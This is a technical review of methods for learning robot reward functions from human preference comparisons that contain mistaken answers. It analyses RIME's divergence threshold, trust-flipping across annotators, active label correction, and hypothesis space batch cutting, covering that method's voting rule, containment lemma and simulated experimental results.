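The program detects mistaken answers using the same model that the answers are supposed to correct. Suppose an early mistake leads the model to assign a probability of 70 per cent to "first" on a question where the correct answer is "second". If the person correctly answers "second", the divergence is −ln 0.3 = 1.2. This is above 0.97, the value at which the threshold settles, so from then on the program would leave that answer out. If the person answers "first" by mistake, the divergence is only 0.36 and the program keeps the answer. If the model were wrong and almost certain, the program would flip each correct answer and count it as further support for the error.

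A program that only updates a belief doesn't have this problem, because every correct answer counts.

The derivation of the threshold is circular in the same way. True and false answers separate only if L is less than ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which means the model already gives every true answer a probability of more than 50 per cent. The proof therefore shows that the detector works for a model that already predicts every true answer correctly. Experiments would have to show whether RIME can turn a poor model into a good one.

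In the Walker task with 30 per cent false answers, Cheng and colleagues replaced the changing threshold with fixed ones. With the threshold at 0.5, the robot earned 98, far less than the 431 it earned with PEBBLE and no filter. That threshold admits only answers to which the model gives a probability of at least 61 per cent, and a new model that hasn't learned to tell the recordings apart gives few answers a probability that high. With a fixed threshold of 1.1, the robot earned 468. In the button task, every fixed threshold they tried was better than no filter.

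Starting with a wide margin and re-sorting all the answers at each update both reduce the risk. Neither helps if the model stays wrong after the margin has narrowed. The safest remedy is probably a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the model's predictions, such as a small set of carefully checked answers.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Random errors are the easiest for this detector to find, because many of them fall on easy questions where the model's prediction is confident. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with errors that depend on what the recordings contain. In one version, the simulated person errs more often when the two recordings are similar. In another, her errors depend on how much the recordings differ in the force the robot applies to its joints, since jerky movement is hard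 to judge. A third version reverses the answers to the questions on which the model predicts the smallest difference in reward.

RIME can hardly detect the third kind. If the model assigns the false answer a probability of 45 per cent, the divergence is 0.8, below the threshold of 0.97, so RIME treats the answer as correct.

Li and colleagues used error rates from 10 to 40 per cent in locomotion and robot-arm tasks. In most settings, learners without a filter did better than RIME. But errors that followed a pattern were not always harder to handle than random ones. In Walker, RIME coped slightly better with errors related to joint force than with random errors at the 10 per cent rate, and the difference grew at higher rates.

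This is the most important result since 2024 for anyone thinking of using RIME, because real mistakes probably follow patterns too. Li and colleagues found that when a language model answers the questions instead of a person, its errors resemble those that depend on features.

Other methods avoid deciding whether to keep or reverse an answer. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds a separate error term to the difference in reward for each answer. The term is zero for an ordinary answer, and a large term can account for a false one without changing the reward function. Only a few answers can have a large term, because otherwise the terms could account for every answer and the program would learn nothing.

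The MCP method of Heo and colleagues (2025) instead blends two answered questions into one new training example and blends their answers in the same proportions. If a question wrongly answered "first" makes up 70 per cent of the mixture and one correctly answered "second" makes up the rest, the model learns to predict "first" with probability 0.7 rather than 1, so no single false answer pulls it towards complete confidence.

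*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward models and learns how much weight to give each one for a particular trajectory. This is meant to avoid having a single model average conflicting answers, whether people disagree with each other or one person is inconsistent. An extra training term spreads the weight among the models so that no single one dominates. In simulated walking and object-handling tasks, the combination predicted preferences more robustly than strong single models and led to more reliable behaviour. The method learns from a stored set of answers, so it doesn't choose questions.

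### Judging people instead of answers

If several people answer, the program can look for unreliable people rather than unreliable answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a trust value between −1 and 1. This value works like the reliability parameter β that Barnett and colleagues gave each teacher, but the program learns it together with the reward function, and it can be negative. If a person's trust value is negative, the program in effect flips all of that person's answers.

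If the program reverses the reward function and every trust value, all its predictions stay the same. The answers therefore can't show whether three people are right and one always gives the opposite answer, or one is right and the other three always give the opposite answer. Hosseini and colleagues settle this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for every trajectory, so the majority decides the first step.

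They ran 200 simulations for each mixture of people. The program always learned the right reward function when three people were reliable and one tended to prefer the worse option, and always learned the reverse when those numbers were swapped. When it started from a large random reward function instead, the starting point influenced the result more than the answers did, and the program was right in only 36 per cent of runs with the reliable majority.

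In the robot tasks, reliable people were always in the majority. Hosseini and colleagues report that their method led to better behaviour than PEBBLE, RIME and MCP when one person in four was an opponent. They acknowledge that RIME and MCP were designed for scattered errors, not for someone who is consistently wrong. Their own method reverses answers only from consistent opponents. If a person gives the opposite answer some of the time, the program just gives her answers less weight.

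Flipping has also helped with real human answers, though the evidence is thin. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a test on two public datasets of comparisons between language-model responses. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human answers, then flipped the ones it disagreed with, 25 per cent of one dataset and 20 per cent of the other. On the first dataset, a language model trained on the full set of answers after flipping beat its starting version 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for one trained on the original answers. On the second, the figures were 60.2 and 59.4 per cent. The researchers treated the answers after flipping as the truth in all their other experiments, so those experiments can't be used to detect mistakes the flipping introduced.

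### Active label correction

A program that suspects an answer can also ask somebody to check it. Active label correction is an established way of doing this for ordinary classification, where each item has a correct label. Taneja and Goel (2024), in *Can Active Label Correction Improve LLM-based Modular AI Systems?*, used it to clean up labels that the language model GPT-3.5 had produced. Their program repeats the following steps:

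1. It trains a model on all the labels, including the wrong ones.
2. If the model is almost certain that a label is wrong, the program replaces it automatically.
3. It sends a fixed number of the remaining labels, those the model finds least probable, to a person for review.
4. It removes other improbable labels from the training set. The number removed is three times the number the person has just corrected, and the program skips this step if its flags are no better than random choice.
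5. It trains a new model on what is left.

The program keeps the person's corrections but undoes the automatic replacements and removals before each new round. An early mistake by the model therefore doesn't become permanent, and the human corrections steadily improve the detector. RIME also keeps early mistakes from becoming permanent, but nobody checks its decisions, so it has no human corrections to improve its detector.

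In three language tasks, people reviewed 17 to 24 per cent fewer items than there were wrong labels, and the final model still did as well as one trained on correct labels. People could review fewer items because automatic correction and filtering deal with some of the errors.

The experiments also support the warning about errors that follow a pattern. In a task of sorting airline queries, a model trained on GPT-3.5's labels was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 97 per cent when the labels had the same proportion of random errors. Taneja and Goel suggest that GPT-3.5's errors were plausible and therefore hard to detect.

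The method was designed for labels that an expert can check, such as whether a passage answers a question. With a comparison question, only the person answering can say which of two robot movements she prefers, and she is the one who may have made the mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about groups. Having new or retrained people relabel the data is a common remedy for poor labels, but when people's preferences differ, there is no single correct answer to check against.

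Published methods that return a suspect comparison to the person who answered it are hard to find. RLTHF is designed to ask people about the comparisons that are hardest for a model, but its experiments took the answers from existing datasets, so nobody looked at a question twice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a larger system, which gathered about a million comparisons in its first stage. People carefully label a small set, language models label a much larger one, and the program tests its reward model against the human labels, which gives it a check that doesn't depend on its own predictions. Where the model does badly, the program looks for new comparisons to label instead of repeating old questions.

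### A second answer or a new question

In the example of 100 answers, the better detector flags 24 and misses four false ones. Suppose the person answers the 24 questions again, still errs 20 per cent of the time, and the new answers replace the old ones. About 4.8 of the new answers will be false, for a total of 8.8 false answers, compared with 12 after flipping. With the poorer detector, the total is 15.2 after re-asking and 26 after flipping, so re-asking can help even when flipping does harm.

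However, the program could get the same result by dropping the 24 answers and asking 24 new questions, since about 4.8 of the new answers would also be false. If anything, the new questions would be better, because the flagged ones are likely to include many close calls, on which the person errs more often. She may also repeat a mistake if she misunderstood the question the first time.

A second answer has more value after a surprise. Take the two candidates A and B again, with a person whose answers fit her true weights 90 per cent of the time, and suppose the program already gives A 90 per cent. If she gives the answer that fits A, the odds rise to 81 to 1, and asking again would yield only 0.03 bits. If she gives the answer that fits B, the odds return to even and asking again would yield 0.53 bits, as much as a first answer would have given at the start. (Starting from even odds, a repeat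 was worth 0.21 bits whichever answer came first.)

This explains why it makes sense to check suspicious answers, but a different question that separates A from B just as clearly would also yield 0.53 bits. For the repeat to be the better choice, it needs some further advantage:

- The program may have no other question that tests the same trade-off as clearly. This is unlikely with a pool of 500,000 simulated trajectories but quite possible with a few dozen recordings of a real robot.
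- The repeat may take less of the person's time, because she has already watched both trajectories.
- The program may need to estimate how often she errs. Someone who errs independently 20 per cent of the time contradicts herself on 32 per cent of repeated questions (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The program can use this to judge whether flipping is likely to help.

The estimate is too optimistic if her mistakes aren't independent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback was systematic and leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They argue that people often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from details of how the question is asked.

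Asking a second person avoids the first person's slips and misunderstandings. Liu and colleagues describe a recent method that uses a D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the person together. But a second person who disagrees may want something else. If the aim is to learn one person's preferences, her own second answer is more relevant, even if it is less reliable.

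## Hypothesis space batch cutting, which tolerates false answers within a batch

A program can tolerate false answers without identifying them if it has an upper limit on how many there could be. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to batches. Its program keeps a set of possible reward functions, asks a batch of questions, and discards every reward function that contradicts too many of the answers. RIME, by contrast, has to judge each answer separately.

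### How answers cut the space

The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions that the program has not yet ruled out. In the experiments each reward function is a neural network, so at the start the space contains every setting of the network's parameters. The batch methods from robotics, which assume that the reward is a weighted sum of hand-made features, can't represent most of these functions.

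If the person says that ξ_A is better than ξ_B, the program discards every candidate that gives ξ_A less reward than ξ_B. With a linear reward, this is the flat cut through the space of weights described at the start. With a neural network, the boundary is curved, and the remaining region may consist of several separate pieces.

In the basic version of the method, a candidate must agree with all k answers in the batch to survive. The survivors form the space for the next batch, so the space never grows. If every answer is true, the true reward function stays in the space.

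One false answer is enough to permanently remove the correct hypothesis, because later answers only narrow down the hypotheses that remain. A program that assigns probabilities to hypotheses could still recover from the mistake.

Learning can sometimes succeed even after the exact true function is lost. A neural network is flexible enough that the space may still contain a function that fits the false answer and agrees with the person on nearly everything else. But the remaining functions have to fit every false answer, and as these accumulate, their other predictions are likely to get worse.

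### Asking where the candidates disagree

The program can't list every candidate, so it works with an ensemble of M = 16 sampled from the space. It plans behaviour using their average reward and divides the recordings into clips of 20 to 50 time steps. It then pairs clips at random, one from the newest recording and one from the recordings it has stored, and checks how the ensemble would answer each comparison:

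score = 4 n₊ n₋ / M²,

where n₊ is the number of candidates that prefer the first clip and n₋ the number that prefer the second. The score is 0 if all 16 agree and 1 if they split evenly. The program asks the person only if the score is above a threshold η, which Xie and colleagues usually set to 0.75. A split of four to twelve scores exactly 0.75 and fails, while a split of five to eleven scores 0.86 and passes. The program continues until it has k questions.

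In the basic version, this ensures that either answer removes some candidates. However, the score depends only on how many candidates are on each side, not on how strongly they prefer one clip. Like volume removal under the logistic model, it can therefore give the highest possible score to a comparison so close that hardly anyone could answer it reliably.

The program also checks each pair on its own, so all ten questions could test the same trade-off. A determinantal point process would prevent this, but some overlap is useful once the program allows for mistaken answers.

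### Eight votes out of ten

To allow for mistakes, Xie and colleagues treat each answer as a vote. A candidate gets one vote for every answer in the batch that it agrees with, and it survives if it has at least

⌊(1 − γ)k⌋

votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. The conservativeness level γ is the largest share of false answers that the program should tolerate in a batch. With k = 10 and γ = 0.2, eight votes are enough. With γ = 0, the rule is the basic version again.

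The table shows the votes for the truth and two rivals in a batch of ten questions. The near rival disagrees with the truth on two questions, and the distant rival on five. In the third column, the person gives two false answers to questions on which the rival agrees with the truth, and in the last column, to questions on which the rival disagrees with it.

| Candidate | No false answers | Two false answers, rival agrees with truth | Two false answers, rival disagrees with truth |
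|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Near rival | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Distant rival | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The truth survives in every case, and the distant rival is always removed. The near rival survives a batch with no mistakes because the program can't distinguish two true answers against it from two false ones. In the third column, the mistakes help remove the near rival, since it loses votes for the false answers as well as for its own errors.

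Votes that a candidate loses in one batch don't count against it in the next. If the ten questions in a batch were about unrelated matters, a candidate that was wrong about only one of them would get nine votes and survive, and it could survive any number of such batches. To remove it, a single batch has to include at least three questions that reveal the same fault. A batch chosen purely for variety could therefore remove very little, so this method needs some of the redundancy that other methods try to avoid.

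Tolerating false answers also slows learning. Suppose a candidate agrees with the truth on 70 per cent of questions, and the questions are independent. If all the answers are true, the candidate survives a batch of ten 3 per cent of the time under the basic rule and 38 per cent of the time when eight votes are enough. Reducing such candidates to fewer than one in a thousand takes two batches under the basic rule and eight under the tolerant one. If two random answers in each batch are false, the tolerant rule needs five batches, while the basic rule removes the truth in the first batch.

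### Two guarantees, and a gap between them

Xie and colleagues prove one result about how fast the program learns and another about whether it keeps the truth. The first assumes that every answer is true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward function predicts all but a share ε of the person's preferences after a total number of answers of at most

O(ζ (d log ζ + log(log(1/ε) / δ)) log(1/ε)).

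Here d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The disagreement coefficient ζ measures how often candidates close to the truth still disagree with one another.

The last factor, log(1/ε), matters most. A program that asks random questions needs roughly d/ε answers, so cutting its error from 10 per cent to 1 per cent takes ten times as many. With disagreement-based questions, the same improvement roughly doubles the bound, because each batch in the proof is large enough to halve the share of comparisons on which the surviving candidates disagree, so each further halving takes one more batch.

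The batches in the proof are much larger than those in the experiments. The proof sets the batch size in proportion to ζ(d log ζ + log(1/δ′)), where δ′ is the chance of failure allowed for one batch. The batch size therefore grows with d, which for neural networks grows with the number of parameters. The networks in the experiments have three hidden layers of 256 units and more than 130,000 parameters, but each batch had only ten questions. The theorem explains why it helps to ask where candidates disagree, but it doesn't predict how many answers a real session would take.

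The second result, the containment lemma, is that the true reward function survives every cut if no batch has more than ⌈γk⌉ false answers (the brackets mean rounding up). Each batch then has at least ⌊(1 − γ)k⌋ true answers, and each of these gives the true reward function a vote. The lemma is stated as holding "regardless of false human preference", but the definition of γ limits the number of false answers per batch.

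The lemma covers only whether the truth stays in the space, but learning also requires eliminating other candidates. With γ = 1, a candidate needs no votes to stay, so the space keeps the truth along with every other candidate. Xie and colleagues give no bound on how quickly the space shrinks when some answers are false.

### How often would a batch stay within the limit?

If mistakes are independent, the lemma fails quickly when γ is set to the person's error rate. Suppose each answer is false with probability 0.2. A batch of ten has two false answers on average, but it has more than two about 32 per cent of the time, and a single batch over that limit is enough to remove the truth for good. The chance that all ten of ten batches stay within the limit is 0.68^10, or about 2 per cent.

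The table shows how much a higher γ would help. The last column is for 120 batches, the length of some of the sessions in the experiments.

| γ | Votes needed out of 10 | One batch within the limit | Ten batches | 120 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 | 68% | 2% | practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 88% | 28% | 1 in 5 million |
| 0.4 | 6 | 97% | 72% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.4% | 94% | 46% |

Even with a γ of 0.5, two and a half times the error rate, the true candidate would survive a long session less than half the time. The vote would also be nearly useless, because a candidate no better than a coin toss gets at least five votes in 62 per cent of batches.

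Larger batches help only if γ is higher than the error rate. With γ at 0.3 and an error rate of 0.2, the chance of going over the limit falls from 12 per cent in a batch of ten to 9 per cent in a batch of 20 and 0.6 per cent in a batch of 100. If γ equals the error rate, the chance rises from 32 per cent to 37 and then 44 per cent for the same batch sizes.

Counting votes separately for each batch can also lead to odd decisions. Suppose the truth contradicts three answers in the first batch and none in the second, while a rival contradicts two in each. The program discards the truth and keeps the rival, even though the truth has 17 votes out of 20 over both batches and the rival has 16.

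A running total over the whole session, much like the counting method of Escamocher and colleagues, would avoid this. If each of 1,200 answers had an independent 20 per cent chance of being false, more than 25 per cent of them would be false in only about one session in 100,000. The program would have to be more lenient early on, when chance has more influence on the total.

In the experiments, Xie and colleagues flipped "a random selection" of a simulated person's answers in each batch. They don't say how many, but the wording suggests the number was fixed, for example two out of ten at a rate of 20 per cent. If so, no batch would have gone over the limit, and the lemma would have applied throughout.

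If they had flipped each answer independently at that rate, about 39 of the 120 batches in a session would have exceeded the limit. The program would almost certainly have discarded the true reward function, and any good result would have to come from similar candidates. Testing each kind of flip would make the experiments easier to interpret.

### Finding candidates that pass the vote

A vote count changes in jumps, so a program can't use gradients to find networks that pass. Xie and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation. For each batch, the program calculates

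s_β( Σ_j s_α(f_j) − ν(1 − γ)k ),

where f_j is the amount by which the candidate's reward for the clip the person chose in question j exceeds its reward for the other. The S-shaped function s rises from 0 to 1, and α, β and ν are settings that the designer tunes. The inner curve turns each answer into something close to a vote, and the outer one turns the total into something close to a pass or a fail. The program multiplies these values over all the batches so far and adjusts each network to increase the product.

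This probably explains much of the method's resistance to mistakes. When a program trains a network with the usual logistic model, the answers that most strongly contradict the network change it the most, and a false answer to an easy question is likely to be among them. In the vote, the S-shaped curve is nearly flat for a strong contradiction, so such an answer has little effect. The outer curve also flattens once a candidate has enough votes, so the program changes the candidate little to fit the remaining answers.

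The same flatness can also preserve a network's mistakes, because a true answer has little effect on a candidate network that is badly wrong about it. The program reduces this risk by improving all 16 networks in parallel from different starting points.

After this search, the program applies the exact rule, removes the networks that fail in any batch, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the rest. If only a few pass, most of the new ensemble will agree because they are near-copies of the same few networks, so the disagreement score may make the program seem more certain than it should be.

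Repeating the search doesn't undo the cuts, because a candidate that fails in one batch also fails the exact rule in every later search. But the program keeps all the answers, so a designer could raise γ partway through and repeat every cut with the new limit. That would bring back some of the discarded candidates, perhaps including the true one. Xie and colleagues don't propose this, but it would be a sensible response if no candidates passed.

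### Six simulated tasks

The paper appeared at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. The following results come from its version of February 2025, which describes six tasks:

- swinging a pole upright on a moving cart (Cartpole-Swingup)
- making a two-legged figure walk (Walker-Walk)
- making a humanoid stand up from the floor (Humanoid-Standup)
- turning a cube in a robot hand (DexMan-Cube)
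- turning a model bunny in the same hand (DexMan-Bunny)
- making a four-legged robot stand on its back feet (Go2-Standup)

At each step, planning software simulated many short sequences of actions and used the learned reward to choose among them, so the robots did not learn a fixed policy for moving. Xie and colleagues ran each method five times per task and scored the resulting behaviour with the true reward function.

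The baseline used PEBBLE's approach to reward learning, training three networks on all the answers under the logistic model. It used the same planning software and a similar rule for choosing questions. In all the main tests with false answers, γ equalled the true error rate.

The first table gives the average scores for the three tasks tested at the most error rates. "Best" is the planning software's score when given the true reward function.

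| Task | Best | Method | 0% false | 10% false | 20% false | 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-Swingup | 148.6 | Baseline | 143.3 | 101.4 | 52.3 | 42.8 |
| Cartpole-Swingup | 148.6 | Batch cutting | 137.8 | 137.0 | 130.7 | 111.3 |
| Walker-Walk | 472.9 | Baseline | 444.4 | 421.2 | 401.8 | 277.0 |
| Walker-Walk | 472.9 | Batch cutting | 459.4 | 441.4 | 447.1 | 417.2 |
| Humanoid-Standup | 210.1 | Baseline | 107.0 | 85.6 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
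| Humanoid-Standup | 210.1 | Batch cutting | 134.7 | 148.0 | 117.9 | 106.5 |

With error-free answers, the two methods had similar scores in Cartpole-Swingup and Walker-Walk. The baseline was 5.5 points ahead in Cartpole-Swingup, but this gap was smaller than either method's standard deviation. When 30 per cent of answers were wrong, the baseline lost 70 per cent of its error-free score in Cartpole-Swingup and 38 per cent in Walker-Walk, while batch cutting lost 19 and 9 per cent.

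The humanoid results are harder to interpret. Batch cutting scored higher with 10 per cent false answers than with none, probably by chance, since the standard deviations were 15 and 31 points. Even with no false answers, its score was well below the best possible.

The other three tasks have negative scores, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Best | Baseline, 0% false | Batch cutting, 0% false | Baseline, 20% false | Batch cutting, 20% false |
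|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DexMan-Cube | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| DexMan-Bunny | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.40 | −0.24 |
| Go2-Standup | −31 | −62 | −44 | −101 | −76 |

Here batch cutting was already ahead without any mistakes, so its lead at 20 per cent mistakes isn't due only to tolerating false answers. In Go2-Standup, it lost 32 points because of mistakes, nearly as many as the 39 the baseline lost. In the two hand tasks, Xie and colleagues also built in a reward for keeping the fingertips close to the object, so the program didn't have to learn everything from answers.

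Comparing scores across error rates makes both methods look more robust than they were, because the sessions with false answers were longer. In Walker-Walk, the program received 800 answers in 80 batches when all the answers were true, and 1,200 in 120 batches when 20 per cent were false. The other tasks had between a third and 60 per cent more answers at the 20 per cent error rate. The Walker-Walk score therefore fell from 459 to 447 even though 400 extra answers had offset some of the harm from the false ones.

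Different ensemble sizes also weaken the comparison between the two methods. Batch cutting averaged 16 networks and the baseline only three, and averaging more networks may itself reduce the effect of false answers. The methods also required different amounts of disagreement to select a question. Any disagreement among the baseline's three networks scores 0.89, which passes its threshold of 0.8, while batch cutting required at least five of its 16 networks to disagree with the rest. A baseline with 16 networks would have shown how much of the advantage comes from voting.

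Xie and colleagues name two further baselines on the project's web page, PREF-BI and Disagreement Learning. They report that batch cutting matched or outperformed these two when all answers were correct, and significantly outperformed existing methods when up to 30 per cent of answers were false. They give no figures on the page.

They also claim that earlier batch methods, including those of Bıyık and Sadigh, don't address false answers and are highly vulnerable to them. That claim is too strong, because those methods use an answer model that expects mistakes. The experiments show that neural networks trained with the logistic model and batch cutting with γ set to zero are both vulnerable, but neither keeps a probabilistic belief over a few reward weights, as Bıyık and Sadigh's methods do.

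### Choosing γ, the threshold and the batch size

Xie and colleagues varied each setting separately in Walker-Walk. With 20 per cent of answers false, performance dropped significantly when γ was 0, as the theory predicts. Setting γ to 0.3, above the true rate, made little difference. Xie and colleagues expect a higher γ to require more answers in general, because each batch removes less of the hypothesis space.

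This result is useful because, in practice, nobody would know a real user's error rate, though the main tests gave the program the exact rate. It suggests guessing high. But it comes from five runs of one task, and a moderate overestimate might do more harm where answers are scarce, as in the hand tasks, which had only 300 to 400 answers per session. Asking some questions twice could give at least a rough estimate of the error rate.

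They compared disagreement thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.75, with no false answers, and found that choosing questions by disagreement sped up learning. Even a threshold of 0 rejects every pair on which the whole ensemble agrees, so none of these settings chooses questions at random. The test therefore compares questions on which at least one network disagrees with the rest to questions on which at least three or at least five do.

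Batches of 5, 10, 15 and 20 questions gave similar results with 20 per cent of answers false. This is unsurprising if the number of flipped answers was fixed, because each of these batch sizes allows exactly 20 per cent of the answers to be false. With independent errors, the batch size could matter more, especially if γ were set above the error rate.

### What real answers might change

All these tests used simulated people whose mistakes were unrelated to how hard the question was. Someone who rarely errs on ordinary comparisons might err much more often on the close ones that this program can select, and γ has to cover the error rate on those. A designer could require a minimum difference in average predicted reward, but this would also exclude some questions on which the candidates strongly disagree.

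Real mistakes may also come in clusters. Suppose a person errs on 10 per cent of questions and γ is 0.2. If her errors are spread evenly, about 7 per cent of batches will have more than two. If she is distracted in every fifth batch and errs 30 per cent of the time there, but only 5 per cent of the time in the others, her overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but about 13 per cent of batches will have more than two errors. Mixing questions from different sittings into the same batch would spread the errors more evenly, but the program would have to wait longer before each cut.
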